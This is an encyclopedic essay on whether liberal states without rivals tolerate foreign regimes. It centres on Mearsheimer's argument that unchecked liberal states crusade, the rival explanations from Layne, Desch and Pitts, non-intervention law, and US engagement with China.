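# Liberal states with unchecked power and the toleration of other regimes

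## What it means for one state to tolerate another's regime

The toleration of foreign regimes is a problem in international relations and political philosophy. It concerns how a state should treat a foreign government whose principles it rejects, and how it actually will. The problem is especially acute for liberal states, which hold competitive elections and protect individual rights by law, because many liberals believe that everyone has those rights, not only their fellow citizens. For most of modern history, a state with such beliefs had rivals strong enough to make acting on them dangerous. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, the United States had no such rival, and scholars have argued ever since about how a liberal state behaves when nobody can stop it. The best-known answer is John Mearsheimer's argument that an unchecked liberal state will crusade. The question has lately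 returned in debates about AI, since a large enough lead in AI might leave a government or coalition with no rivals at all.

Political scientists call the situation after 1991 unipolarity, meaning that one state has no rival of comparable strength. A bipolar world has two leading states, as during the Cold War, and a multipolar world has three or more. Unipolarity falls short of empire because the other states still govern themselves. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a book on the subject, wrote that no earlier great power had enjoyed such military, economic, technological and geographical advantages as the United States. According to *Unrest Assured*, Wohlforth had argued in 1999 that this lead would last for decades and keep the peace. But a reply to Wohlforth and Stephen Brooks from the Cato Institute, an American think tank, treats unipolarity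 as a thing of the past.

Regime change occurs when a state openly or covertly removes or replaces another country's government or form of government. In the political scientist Lindsey O'Rourke's definition, quoted in a review in The Austrian, "regime" can mean either a state's leadership or its political processes and institutions. Changing one is very different from changing the other. Downes and Monten, in *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy*, distinguish between operations that only remove a leader and operations that build new institutions. The American-backed coup in Iran in 1953 left the country with a dictator friendlier to Washington, while the American occupations of Japan and West Germany after 1945 remade both political systems.

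Democracy promotion is any policy meant to make other countries more democratic, from aid and election monitoring to war. It only partly overlaps with regime change. Election monitoring does not overthrow governments, and the American-backed coup in Chile in 1973 brought in Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship. Liberal crusading is a liberal state's use of coercion to spread liberal government abroad. Revolutionary France came close to announcing such a policy. According to Kunig's encyclopedia article *Intervention, Prohibition of* (2008), France wrote non-intervention into a constitutional act in May 1790, promised help in November 1792 to every people that wished to recover its liberty, and then put non-intervention into the constitution of June 1793.

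Both crusaders and their critics appeal to self-determination, a people's claim to settle its own form of government without outside control. Both can do so because the claim can be made for a people or for its state. The UN General Assembly's *Declaration on Principles of International Law concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) grants "all peoples" the right to determine their political status and, in a separate passage, "every State" the right to choose its political system. In a working democracy the two rights mostly coincide. Under a dictator they may not, so an advocate of intervention can argue that the people never chose the regime, and a critic can reply that they didn't choose the foreign army either.

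To tolerate a regime, a state must first object to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration* divides the concept into an objection, a reason for acceptance that outweighs the objection without cancelling it, and a limit beyond which the reasons for rejection outweigh those for acceptance. So a liberal government tolerates an absolute monarchy if it thinks the monarchy is wrong, sees some reason to leave it in place, and would change its mind if, say, the king began to massacre his subjects. Liberal philosophers disagree about where the limit lies. A government with no objection to the monarchy either approves of it or does not care. Whether a government trades with a regime does not show whether it tolerates it. A government may buy oil from a dictatorship because it approves of the regime, because it is indifferent, or because it dislikes the dictator but thinks the country's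 constitution is none of its business. It may also refuse the oil and leave the regime alone.

### Degrees of interference

States can influence one another's politics in many ways, and international lawyers judge these mainly by whether they are coercive. CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention*, a page from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, reports how most of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a study of international law and cyber operations, define coercion. They consider an act coercive if it could compel a state to do something it otherwise would not do, in a matter the state is entitled to decide for itself. Persuasion and propaganda do not meet this definition.

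Persuasion is the mildest form of interference. Kunig treats criticism of another country's internal politics as lawful if facts support it, but counts broadcasts meant to stir up revolt as subversion. Aid goes further because it changes what people in the other country can afford to do. A donor may cut it off without breaking the rule against intervention, because no state has a right to receive development aid. But Kunig classes giving money or weapons to insurgents as prohibited intervention.

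Sanctions are the hard case because those who impose them intend to cause harm and change a decision, but almost every economic act in a connected world puts pressure on somebody. Kunig finds state practice too varied to provide a precise test. Jamnejad and Wood (2009) record in *The Principle of Non-intervention* that Brazil proposed extending the UN Charter's ban on force to economic force during the Charter's negotiation, but the proposal failed.

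Unlike the rest, covert action is secret, and it can be mild or lethal. In *Covert Regime Change*, O'Rourke (2018) counts assassinating leaders, sponsoring coups, meddling in elections and secretly aiding dissidents as covert action. The most extreme means is open force, which includes blockade, bombing, invasion and occupation. Ryan Grauer, reviewing O'Rourke's book in *Roundtable 13-3* (Rovner, Grauer and colleagues, 2021), writes that open operations need large forces, long preparation and a good deal of diplomacy. He argues that this makes them more demanding than covert operations but also more likely to succeed.

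### Two kinds of toleration

Modus vivendi toleration is restraint that lasts only while neither side can win without unacceptable losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's historical example is the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, in which Catholic and Lutheran rulers in the Holy Roman Empire agreed to live side by side. They were roughly equal in strength and preferred coexistence to more fighting, though neither camp had come to think better of the other's religion. Trust does not grow easily under such an arrangement, because a party that becomes stronger may see no further reason for tolerance. Kant refused to call this peace. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that exhausted enemies who sign a treaty while silently keeping their old claims for a better moment have made only a truce.

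Principled toleration is restraint that a state would keep even if it could easily impose its will. Italy's conduct towards Vatican City is a plausible example. The pope rules there as an absolute monarch, which Italy's constitution would never allow, and Italian police could seize the territory within hours, but no Italian government proposes to do so. Like most real cases, this one is ambiguous, because Italy's treaty with the Vatican and its many Catholic voters also give it reasons for restraint.

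Some philosophers reserve the word "toleration" for principled restraint. In *Toleration*, Cohen (2013) holds that someone who refrains from interfering out of fear or laziness is not tolerating anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia likewise requires that toleration be voluntary, but adds that the weak can also be tolerant, provided they would not suppress others if they had the power. This last condition is the important one, but nobody can observe whether the weak meet it while they lack power.

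The way states act once the balance of power has gone would distinguish the two kinds. Official statements help little beforehand, because a state that is merely waiting for its chance also has reason to sound principled. Even afterwards, restraint may not come from principle. A state without rivals is more like a king with a religious minority among his subjects than a party to the Peace of Augsburg, and a king may leave a minority in peace only because persecuting it would do him more harm than good. Similarly, a dominant state that spares a poor and mountainous dictatorship may only have decided that occupying it would not be worthwhile. American restraint towards Russia after 1991 is also weak evidence of principle, because Russia kept its nuclear weapons. Stronger evidence would come from cases in which the dominant state strongly dislikes a regime, could remove it with little difficulty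 or risk, and still holds back.

An intervention does not by itself prove that a state's earlier restraint was insincere, because principled toleration also has limits and the regime may have crossed them. It would help to know whether the state set the same limits when it was weaker, and whether it applies them to friendly regimes.

### The rule of non-intervention

Kant gave the rule its classic philosophical form in the fifth of his preliminary articles: "No State Shall by Force Interfere with the Constitution or Government of Another State". He rejects one possible justification for interference, that a badly governed state gives offence to the subjects of other states, because its bad example serves them as a warning and infringes nobody's rights. Interference violates the rights of a people struggling with its own troubles and makes the autonomy of every state insecure. Kant allows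 one exception. If a state has split into two parts that each claim the whole, an outsider may help one of them, since no common government remains to interfere with. Otherwise the prohibition is strict, and he lists it among the articles that hold whatever the circumstances.

Kant did not think all constitutions equally good. Another article of the same essay requires every state to be a republic, by which he meant representative government with the executive separate from the legislature. He hoped that a powerful and enlightened people would make itself a republic and that other states would choose to join it in a federation. He therefore shared the goal of liberals who would impose such government on other states by force, but he ruled out using force to achieve it.

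The legal rule is more recent. Article 2(1), in *Chapter I* of the United Nations Charter of 1945, makes the sovereign equality of members the basis of the organisation. Article 2(4) forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 2(7) keeps the organisation out of essentially domestic matters, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. Kunig points out that Article 2(7) binds only UN organs, though people often cite it as the general ban on intervention. The wider duty of non-intervention between states rests on customary law. Kunig traces this duty to sovereign equality, and the General Assembly spelled it out in 1970.

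The leading case is the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). The United States had trained, armed and financed the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government. The court held, by twelve votes to three, that the United States had breached its duty not to intervene. It would not contemplate a right to intervene against a state on the ground that it "has opted for some particular ideology or political system". When the United States complained about human rights in Nicaragua, the court answered that force was not the proper way to secure respect for them.

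The rule has exceptions. A lawful government may invite foreign troops in, a state under armed attack may defend itself, and the Security Council may authorise force against a threat to peace, a phrase it has stretched since 1991 to cover grave abuses inside a country. Many writers would add humanitarian intervention without the Council's authorisation, but Kunig concludes that the law does not allow it. Enforcement is weak. The United States took no part in the later phase of the Nicaragua case, and Kant knew of no state that had ever given up a plan because leading seventeenth-century legal writers such as Grotius or Pufendorf told it to.

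### The democratic peace

One reason liberals want other states to become liberal is the democratic peace, the finding that democracies rarely fight one another. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, quote a description of it as the nearest thing to an empirical law in their field. Kant had suggested that citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate because they have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt, while a ruler who owns the state need not give up any of his comforts. But this predicts caution towards every opponent, and the finding concerns only pairs of democracies. Researchers also cannot assign governments to countries at random, so some third factor might explain the pattern. *Triangulating War* (2018) reports that the effect reverses once the statistical model allows for common enemies. Pairs of democracies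 are then more prone to disputes than mixed pairs, and the data contain 177 deadly disputes between democracies from 1816 to 2001. A dispute need not be a war, however; the United States and Canada have had twelve since 1974. And if democracies share enemies partly because they are democracies, holding common enemies constant removes some of the effect the model is supposed to measure. The reversal is a serious challenge to the usual explanations, but a weaker one to the observation that democracies seldom go to war with each other. A liberal government that accepts the finding has a security reason, in addition to any moral one, to want dictatorships gone.

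### Western interventions from 1991 to 2011

Scholars on all sides argue from the same short run of cases. The main ones, in order of date, are these:

- **1991, Kuwait.** With the Security Council's authority, a coalition under American leadership drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait. Saddam Hussein stayed in power in Baghdad.
- **1991, northern Iraq.** Western forces protected Kurdish civilians from the Iraqi government.
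- **1992, Somalia.** American and other troops went in to secure food relief after the state had collapsed.
- **1994, Haiti.** An American-led force restored the elected president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide, whom the army had overthrown in 1991.
- **1995, Bosnia.** NATO aircraft bombed Bosnian Serb forces during the civil war.
- **1999, Kosovo.** NATO bombed Yugoslavia without the Security Council's authorisation.
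- **2001, Afghanistan.** The United States and its allies overthrew the Taliban government after the attacks of 11 September.
- **2003, Iraq.** The United States, Britain and a "coalition of the willing" invaded, removed Saddam Hussein's government and occupied the country.
- **2011, Libya.** A NATO-led coalition intervened on the side of insurgents, who overthrew Muammar Gaddafi.

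## Mearsheimer's argument that an unchecked liberal state will crusade

John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, is a realist. Realists hold that states have no government above them to keep them safe, so each must look after itself and watch the power of the others. On this view, a great power's ideology should make little difference to its foreign policy. American policy after the Cold War did not fit this view, and in *The Great Delusion*, Mearsheimer (2018) blames liberalism. He argues that a liberal state with no rival great power will almost always try to turn other countries into liberal democracies. This strategy, which he calls liberal hegemony, also includes opening the world economy and building international institutions, but democracy comes first. In lecture slides also titled *The Great Delusion*, Mearsheimer (2019) puts three asterisks beside the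 spread of democracy and one beside each of the other two aims.

Mearsheimer objects to liberalism only as a foreign policy. He thinks it is an excellent way to run a country and considers himself lucky to live in the United States.

### From disagreement to regime change

Mearsheimer begins by claiming that reason cannot bring everyone to agree on how to live. Nearly everyone wants to survive, but beyond that people disagree, and some care so much that they will kill over the question. So far he agrees with the liberals he describes. He thinks their mistake is to treat people as individuals first and members of groups second, which leads them to underrate nationalism. He blames nationalism for most of the later failures.

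Liberals have three remedies for the danger of violence. They hold that all people have inalienable rights, including the right to live as they like without infringing the rights of others. They teach citizens to put up with ways of life they despise. And because some citizens will never learn this, liberals set a strong state above everyone to write the rules, settle disputes and stop fights. Mearsheimer observes that if respect for rights were as strong as liberals hope, nobody would need a state to keep the peace. He concludes that within a country, disagreement is stronger than the shared belief in rights.

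Mearsheimer's argument about foreign policy rests mainly on the liberal belief in rights. Liberals think everyone has rights, whether or not a government grants them. On this view, a prisoner tortured by police in another country suffers the same wrong as one tortured at home. The slides summarize this step as "Individualism + Inalienable Rights = Universalism". Mearsheimer claims only that the belief gives a liberal government a powerful incentive to get involved, since the government could still deplore the torture and do nothing more.

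A liberal state could respond to abuses abroad with a protest, an offer of asylum or a rescue. Mearsheimer thinks the logic goes further, because stopping one abuse leaves the abusive government in place. Foreigners' rights are safest in a liberal democracy, so the liberal state is drawn towards toppling autocrats and replacing them with democracies. It also expects a world of democracies to be at peace, if democracies do not fight one another, and its governments to have less to fear from nuclear proliferation and terrorism. Finally, it expects liberalism at home to be safer, because every liberal society contains people who would overturn it, and foreign autocrats might help them. A policymaker who doubts one of these reasons can still act on the others. This makes the theory more plausible but also harder to test, since a government that removes a hostile dictator for its own safety may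 be following liberal or realist logic.

The last step in Mearsheimer's argument is that a liberal state needs the opportunity to crusade. While two or more great powers exist, each has to worry that another will attack it, so liberal states among them "talk like liberals and act like realists". A sole great power has no such worry and is free to act on its beliefs. Mearsheimer's evidence comes from the presidencies of Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama, from 1993 to 2017. He also counts seven American wars since 1989, which kept the country fighting in two years out of every three. That count doesn't show why the United States fought. It presumably includes the 1991 war over Kuwait, which restored an emir rather than establishing a liberal democracy.

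In the slides, Mearsheimer adds another cause, American nationalism, which he says supplied "an unhealthy dose of hubris". His example is Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state. This addition is awkward for the general theory, because the words "almost always" in the book require liberalism and unipolarity to be enough by themselves to make a state crusade. If the state also needs an inflated idea of its own nation, a liberal state with a humbler one might not crusade, even in a unipolar world.

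### Two kinds of liberal

Mearsheimer divides liberals into modus vivendi liberals and progressive liberals. (Modus vivendi liberalism is a view about domestic government, unrelated to modus vivendi toleration between states.) Modus vivendi liberals understand rights as freedoms from interference, such as freedom of the press and the right to own property. They want the state to keep order and otherwise stay out of the way. John Locke, Adam Smith and Friedrich Hayek are in this group. Progressive liberals want those freedoms too, but also believe in rights that a government has to supply, above all equal opportunity. They include the philosophers John Rawls and Ronald Dworkin, and Francis Fukuyama, who suggested in 1989 that liberal democracy had no serious competitor left.

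According to Mearsheimer, progressive and modus vivendi liberals differ in what they think a government can accomplish. Progressives trust it to redesign parts of society, while modus vivendi liberals expect most such projects to fail. Some progressives also write as if reason could discover the good life, but he finds that they back down when pressed, so he does not treat this as a real difference.

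This is the difference that matters for foreign policy, because building a democracy in a conquered country is social engineering on an enormous scale, often by officials who cannot speak the language. Someone who doubts that officials can manage their own country's economy ought to doubt that they can manage another country's politics. Mearsheimer describes a liberal state whose leaders do not have these doubts, because he thinks the progressives have won. He attributes their victory to the complexity of modern life, which he says forces any government to involve itself in education, housing, social security and labour relations, rather than to better arguments. He therefore uses "liberalism" in the rest of the book to mean the progressive kind.

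This is one of the weaker links in the argument. The need to run a pension system explains why a state has a large bureaucracy at home, but not why its leaders would think they could remake a foreign country. Jack Snyder, reviewing the book in *Roundtable XI-2* (Jervis, Layne and colleagues, 2019), names Sweden beside the United States as a model of the liberal welfare state, and Sweden has not gone crusading, though it has never had the power to. Politicians also do not divide neatly into modus vivendi and progressive liberals. A review in The American Conservative places Ronald Reagan among the heirs of modus vivendi liberalism, but his government armed the contras in Nicaragua. When Bush declared in 2003 that the advance of freedom was America's calling, he cited Reagan's speech at Westminster as one precedent. Mearsheimer can reply that Reagan was waging the Cold War and had realist reasons.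 Even so, the same person can distrust government at home and be ambitious abroad, so the triumph of the progressives seems less important to the theory than the book suggests.

### Why toleration at home does not carry over abroad

A liberal state lets its citizens be monks or gamblers because nobody can prove which life is better. Mearsheimer (2019), in *Realism and Restraint*, an essay adapted from the book's last chapter, concedes that the same reasoning ought to discourage liberal states from interfering with monarchies or theocracies. He thinks it fails to do so because liberals have firmer views about the good life than they admit. They are sure that everyone should live under a state that guarantees individual rights, and they do not regard this as one opinion among many.

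A liberal state's willingness to intervene against dictatorships is less puzzling in light of whom it tolerates at home. It tolerates a monastery with strict rules because the monks may leave, but it does not tolerate a father who locks up his daughters, however sincere his beliefs. To a liberal, a dictator looks more like the father than the abbot, so intervening against a dictatorship can seem like applying the same rule to foreigners.

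But the police who free the daughters act under laws that bind the whole family and that its adult members help make. A foreign army has no such standing. A liberal can therefore accept that everyone has the same rights and still deny that any powerful state may enforce them anywhere. Kant, who wanted republics everywhere but ruled out imposing them, took roughly this position. Mearsheimer classes him as a progressive liberal, so at least one of Mearsheimer's own progressives did not support crusading. The National Interest's *John Mearsheimer and the Future of the Damaged Liberal Dream* makes a related criticism. It shares Mearsheimer's support for American restraint, but argues that restraint should rest on respect for international norms, and that the liberal tradition itself once taught this.

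Mearsheimer could fairly answer that he is describing what powerful liberal states do, whatever the best liberal philosophers would advise. But if liberal principles allow both crusading and restraint, he cannot deduce from them that such states will crusade, and his argument has to rest on how liberal states have behaved.

The book also gives a psychological explanation for liberal intolerance. Liberals feel vulnerable because their enemies could use liberal freedoms to destroy the regime, and they feel superior because they think the world would be better if every state were liberal. Locke defended toleration but refused it to Catholics and atheists because he thought neither could be trusted. Under unipolarity after 1991, the United States had less to fear from foreign autocrats, so it should have become less intolerant if vulnerability was the main motive. If it became more intolerant,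 superiority must have been the stronger motive.

### Engagement with China

Mearsheimer bases his account on three American policies: the eastward enlargement of NATO and the European Union, the plan to spread democracy across the Middle East (the Bush Doctrine), and engagement with China. Engagement with China is the most useful of the three for understanding toleration because it involved no force.

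In June 1989 the Chinese army killed protesters around Tiananmen Square in Beijing. The United States suspended arms sales but kept trading with China. In 1993 Clinton made the next annual renewal of China's normal trade status conditional on China improving human rights, but in 1994 he dropped the condition although China had made little progress. Congress voted in 2000 to make the status permanent, and China joined the World Trade Organization the following year. American officials argued that trade would enlarge the middle class, which would want a say in government, and that joining international bodies would get Beijing used to following rules. China became much richer, and the Communist Party stayed in power.

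In his reply to the reviewers in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, Mearsheimer insists that liberal thinking drove this policy and was not a cover for commerce or strategy. If he is right, the United States traded with China partly to convert it. Whether that is intolerant depends on what toleration rules out.

Toleration does not rule out trying to change someone's mind. A Protestant who argues with his Catholic neighbour every Sunday, but would never have the neighbour punished, is tolerating a religion he hopes will disappear. Locke likewise held that rulers may persuade people in matters of faith but may not compel them. Trade that Beijing wanted and was free to refuse counts as persuasion. The condition of 1993 comes closer to compulsion, since Chinese exporters faced much higher tariffs unless their government changed how it treated its own citizens. Clinton retreated from the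 condition a year later, which suggests that the United States was prepared to give up little to secure compliance.

It is hard to see the Chinese regime as a victim of intolerance when it understood what Americans hoped engagement would achieve, accepted the trade and benefited from it. A critic might object that engagement was more devious than open argument, because Americans hoped trade would gradually loosen the Party's hold on power whether or not the Party agreed. But Chinese leaders had long warned their officials against "peaceful evolution", by which they meant a Western effort to undo communism without war. They judged that they could have trade without elections, and they seem to have been right.

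US engagement with China supports only part of Mearsheimer's thesis. It is good evidence that American leaders wanted China to become liberal, but no evidence that they would have used force to make it so. It also cannot show that they held back on principle, because China's nuclear weapons could explain their restraint. "Liberal hegemony" covers both trade agreements and invasions, so a reader can easily mistake evidence that leaders wanted to change a regime for evidence that they were willing to use force to do it.

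The realist alternative to engagement would have been harsher on China. Mearsheimer thinks that the United States must stop China from dominating Asia, and he criticises supporters of engagement for failing to see this. He would think so whatever government China had, since he holds that the ideology of another country's leaders matters little when deciding whether to work with them. A realist of this kind opposes Chinese power but has no objection to Chinese communism, so he is not tolerating communism when he leaves it alone. For about two decades the Communist Party was probably better off with American liberals who hoped to convert it than it would have been with realists who wanted to contain it.

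In *Bound to Fail*, Mearsheimer (2019) extends the theory from the liberal state to the order it builds, meaning the institutions through which states manage their dealings. The kind of order depends on the distribution of power and, if there is only one great power, also on that power's ideology. A sole power with a universal creed builds an order that spreads the creed. Mearsheimer does not think that every unchecked state will interfere everywhere, because a sole power without such a creed builds what he calls an agnostic order, which leaves other countries' domestic politics alone.

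Mearsheimer also argues that the liberal order could not last. Liberal excesses provoked a nationalist backlash, while engagement and the open economy sped up China's rise, which ended the unipolarity on which the order depended. After it ends, he expects a realist order to manage the world economy, and China and the United States each to lead a smaller order through which they will compete.

### The single-case objection

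Mearsheimer uses sweeping language in the book, writing at one point that powerful liberal states "invariably" pursue liberal hegemony and at another that they will "almost always" do so when they can. Jennifer Pitts, a political theorist who also teaches at Chicago, asked in her review how anyone could know this. If the United States after the Cold War is the only liberal hegemon ever to have existed, the theory has a sample of one. She suggested that it might be more useful to write the history of American foreign policy than to generalise about liberal hegemons. The reviewer in The National Interest similarly complained that Mearsheimer writes about what "liberal great powers" do when he should be examining the American record.

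Mearsheimer agreed that this is the only case and that more would help, but he replied that one can still work out a theory and check whether the evidence from that case fits it.

His reply is reasonable up to a point. A single case can test a mechanism, because it contains many separate decisions. Historians can ask what officials said in private, which dictators they left alone, and whether policy changed when the presidency did. If liberal convictions had no part in those decisions, the theory would be wrong even about the United States. But one case cannot show how often unchecked liberal states crusade, so it cannot establish that they "invariably" do. The number of decisions does not solve this problem, because the same country made all of them, with the same institutions and much the same foreign policy establishment. The real cause could be something peculiar to America, such as the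 hubris Mearsheimer himself mentions.

The starting date also matters. The book studies the years from 1993, but according to the reply to Pitts, liberal thinking took over American policy after 1989. The theory covers the decision to leave Saddam Hussein in power in early 1991 only if the period starts at the earlier date. The decision would then be a conspicuous act of restraint at the very start of the period, although the Soviet Union still existed for another ten months.

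Mearsheimer qualifies "invariably" in *Realism and Restraint*. He writes that liberal states have "little agency" when the chance of liberal hegemony first arises, because the benefits look great and nobody has yet seen the drawbacks, but that they may be able to give up the policy after it has failed for long enough. This claim is more believable but weaker, since it makes crusading the probable first choice of an inexperienced power instead of a fixed trait of liberal states.

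Mearsheimer made a more important concession to William Wohlforth, another reviewer, who asked whether the Soviet Union would also have gone too far if it had won the Cold War. Mearsheimer agreed that it would have behaved much as the United States did. He wrote that any state with a universalistic ideology is likely to try to rebuild the world in its own image. Communism is such an ideology, but nationalism is not, because it concerns one people. In his theory, then, the cause of crusading is the combination of unchecked power and a belief, such as liberalism, that one political system is right for all of humanity. The book therefore gives reason to worry about both a liberal and a communist sole power, but no reason to expect the liberal one to be more intrusive or to prefer the communist one.

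### Mearsheimer's statements of 2026

In February 2026 Mearsheimer told the journalist Chris Hedges, in *What Will the Future Look Like in the ‘New World Order?’*, that unipolarity had lasted from roughly 1993 until about 2017. He said most people now agree that the world is multipolar. Seven years earlier, in *Realism and Restraint*, he had been less certain and thought a Chinese slump might still bring unipolarity back.

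American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Mearsheimer placed the capture in a long line of American moves against left-leaning governments in the hemisphere, including the coups in Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973. He did not treat it as a liberal crusade, and he found it new that Donald Trump did not bother to justify it in liberal language. He told Josephine Ma, in *John Mearsheimer on Trump and why Iran isn’t Venezuela*, that Trump claims a right to interfere in other states whenever he sees fit, and called this a bad precedent. The Chicago Maroon, a student newspaper, reported a lecture that month in which he described Trump as selective in the use of force and wary of conflict with great powers. In a June lecture in Athens, *Why Realism Explains Contemporary Geopolitical Developments Better Than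 Alternative Theories*, Mearsheimer (2026) still defended realism as the best guide to world politics.

Mearsheimer's theory can account for US action in Venezuela, because he expects each great power in a world with several to dominate its own region, ruthlessly if necessary. But if the United States seizes foreign presidents while it has rivals and without professing liberal aims, removing a foreign leader is not by itself a sign of liberalism. A liberal crusade would be wider in scope. It would try to make countries liberal wherever they are, including those with no strategic value, and to build democracies after the old rulers have gone.

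### What the theory predicts

Mearsheimer's argument has consequences that historians and political scientists can check. Some of them he draws himself, and others follow from what he writes.

1. Efforts to make other countries liberal should increase sharply when the Cold War ends and decline as China and Russia become great powers. An equally strong campaign before 1989 would count against him.
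2. Officials should give liberal reasons in private as well as in speeches, and realists should be prominent among the opponents. Mearsheimer says that most realists did oppose the three policies he examines.
3. Abuse of rights should predict the targets better than oil, military bases or location. Friendly autocrats should come under pressure too, so American treatment of Saudi Arabia is an obvious test.
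4. Democracy should be a goal in the planning and not only in the announcement. Mearsheimer admits that the Bush administration did little to prepare for a democratic Iraq, but attributes this to a foolish belief that democracy would come easily.
5. Presidents of both parties should end up with much the same policy, even if they campaigned against it. Obama promised nation-building at home, and then intervened in Libya and sent troops back to Iraq in 2014.
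6. A sole great power with a different universal creed should also try to convert the world, while one with no such creed should not. History offers no example of either, so evidence can come only from weaker parallels, such as states that dominated a region.
7. If the United States lost its rivals again, liberal hegemony should return. Snyder thinks that liberals could learn to pursue a more modest version. Mearsheimer expects a modest version to grow into the full one, though he sees "a glimmer of hope" that Americans will remember how the first attempt went.

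## Rival explanations: American creed, economic interest or power itself

Mearsheimer's theory depends on both a universal creed and an absence of rivals. His critics mostly agree that the United States interfered a great deal in other countries after 1991, but they disagree about why. Christopher Layne, a fellow realist who also opposes American crusading, thinks the creed was shaping American policy nearly a century before the rivals disappeared. Jennifer Pitts thinks the creed was largely a cover for American dominance and business interests. William Wohlforth suspects that any state with so much power would have done something similar. If Layne is right, other regimes have reason to worry about a liberal great power even while it has rivals. If Wohlforth is right, they would be no safer if the dominant power had a different creed.

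### A creed older than unipolarity

In the collection by Jervis and colleagues, Layne dates the American pursuit of liberal hegemony to 1898, when the United States defeated Spain and then annexed the Philippines. He sees the annexation as the first American attempt at liberal social engineering overseas. Woodrow Wilson later intervened in Mexico and the Caribbean, promising to teach people there to elect good men, and went to war with Germany in 1917 believing that only a democratic Germany would keep the peace. After 1945, the United States demanded free elections and open trade in East Central Europe, where the Soviet Union wanted obedient governments as a buffer against another German invasion. Layne blames the Cold War largely on this demand. In his account, the Soviet Union behaved like a traditional great power, while American leaders could not accept any region being closed to their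 ideas and trade.

Layne accepts that power matters. He says American beliefs stayed the same while American strength grew, until the country could act on them. But he denies that the United States first had to become the only great power. He borrows a concept from Mearsheimer's earlier work, unbalanced multipolarity, in which several great powers exist but one is appreciably stronger than the others. He also calls 1945 America's first unipolar moment. American factories then produced more than half of the world's output, and no other country had the atomic bomb. Even at its peak, the Soviet economy was barely 40 per cent the size of the American one.

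Mearsheimer replies that wealth is not the same as military power. Apart from 1917 and 1918, the United States deployed few forces before 1941, and in 1945 the Soviet army was the strongest in the world. American conduct after the First World War is a bigger problem for Layne, because the United States refused to join the League of Nations and brought its troops home from Europe. A government determined to remake the world would have been unlikely to do either.

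This reply works well for Europe but not for the Caribbean. Desch (2008), in *America's Liberal Illiberalism*, counts at least seven occasions on which Wilson used the armed forces to change regimes in Cuba, the Dominican Republic, Haiti and Mexico. No other great power could stop him there. Mearsheimer could call these realist interventions in a great power's own region, but a state that only wanted to dominate Mexico would not need to care whether Mexicans elected good men. A liberal state can apparently crusade wherever it has no local rival, whatever the distribution of power elsewhere.

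Layne's evidence about the Soviet Union is weaker. He argues that American officials wanted to remove the Soviet regime, and cites NSC 20/4, a 1948 policy paper. But the passage he quotes calls for a change in how "the government in power in Russia" conducted its foreign relations, which would have left that government in place. Layne also says that the United States had to give up its hopes of regime change once the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, as Mearsheimer would predict.

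Unlike Mearsheimer, Layne doubts that a liberal America could ever adopt a strategy of restraint. The interwar years are evidence against this view, because Americans were no less liberal in the 1920s and still kept their army out of Europe.

### Why liberals might find other regimes intolerable

Michael Desch, another realist, tries to explain why American liberals find it so hard to tolerate other kinds of government. He builds on the political scientist Louis Hartz, who argued in 1955 that Americans never had a feudal order to overthrow and so never had to reconcile liberalism with a rival tradition. Liberalism seemed so natural to them that they found anything else unintelligible, and therefore frightening.

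Desch also attributes four assumptions to the American liberal tradition: development is easy, all good things go together, radicalism and revolution are bad, and democracy matters more than order. Someone who holds them will expect a fallen dictatorship to become a prosperous, friendly democracy without much trouble. They will also struggle to understand why anyone would resist, except out of malice, so they will see little point in bargaining with those who do or containing them. Desch thinks that without this tradition, Americans would have treated terrorism more like a chronic crime problem and settled for containing it.

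The tradition hardly changes, so it cannot explain changes in American policy. Desch explains them by relative power, as Mearsheimer does, but he allows for differences between regions. Wilson worked mainly through agreements and institutions in Europe, where the United States was not yet dominant, and sent troops to the Caribbean, where it was.

Desch is less convincing when he moves from the United States to liberal states in general. He cites a finding that they waged 65 per cent of the wars from 1871 to 1965 that were not between major powers. But this figure does not show why the wars were fought, and in those decades Britain and France fought many wars to take or keep colonies, not to set up elected governments. He also says that he can think of no powerful liberal state that has declined to pursue hegemony, whereas non-liberal powers such as Sparta and Bismarck's Germany often did.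 But a state can be cautious about expanding and still be intolerant of the regimes within its reach, as Sparta was in preferring its allies to be oligarchies.

Desch traces liberal intolerance of other regimes to Kant, even though Kant forbade states to interfere with another state's constitution. He notes that Kant allowed states to demand that their neighbours leave the lawless state of nature, and wrote of an "unjust enemy" whose declared principles would make peace impossible. Desch takes this enemy to be any state that is not a republic. But Kant's definition concerns how a state proposes to treat others, so a peaceful monarchy would not meet it. Kenneth Waltz, in *Structural Realism after the Cold War*, places Kant among the liberals who wanted free government to spread but warned against actively spreading it, and Wilson and Clinton among the interventionists. Waltz's reading seems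 better, and it limits Desch's argument to the American version of liberalism.

One reviewer in The National Interest complained that what Mearsheimer calls liberalism is close to neoconservatism, the belief that America's mission and its security both require it to spread democracy. Desch would see little difference between the two, because he argues that the neoconservatives around George W. Bush shared all four liberal assumptions and differed from other liberals mainly in caring less about international institutions. But he admits that an earlier generation of neoconservatives was far less optimistic about making other countries democratic.

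### Friendly autocrats and American capital

Pitts doubts that the creed explains much. In her review in the collection by Jervis and colleagues, she writes that liberal hegemony may be the policy some liberals want, but it poorly describes what American policy has been. The United States has been a reliable ally and arms supplier to Saudi Arabia, an absolute monarchy that Mearsheimer's book hardly mentions. It gave money and military aid to Suharto's Indonesia and Yoweri Museveni's Uganda. Clinton, whom Mearsheimer counts among the liberal crusaders, did not stop the genocide in Rwanda and acted late in Bosnia. Pitts accepts that Kosovo in 1999 and Libya in 2011 fit Mearsheimer's theory, but she does not believe that a desire to spread democracy explains nearly 800 American bases in more than seventy countries.

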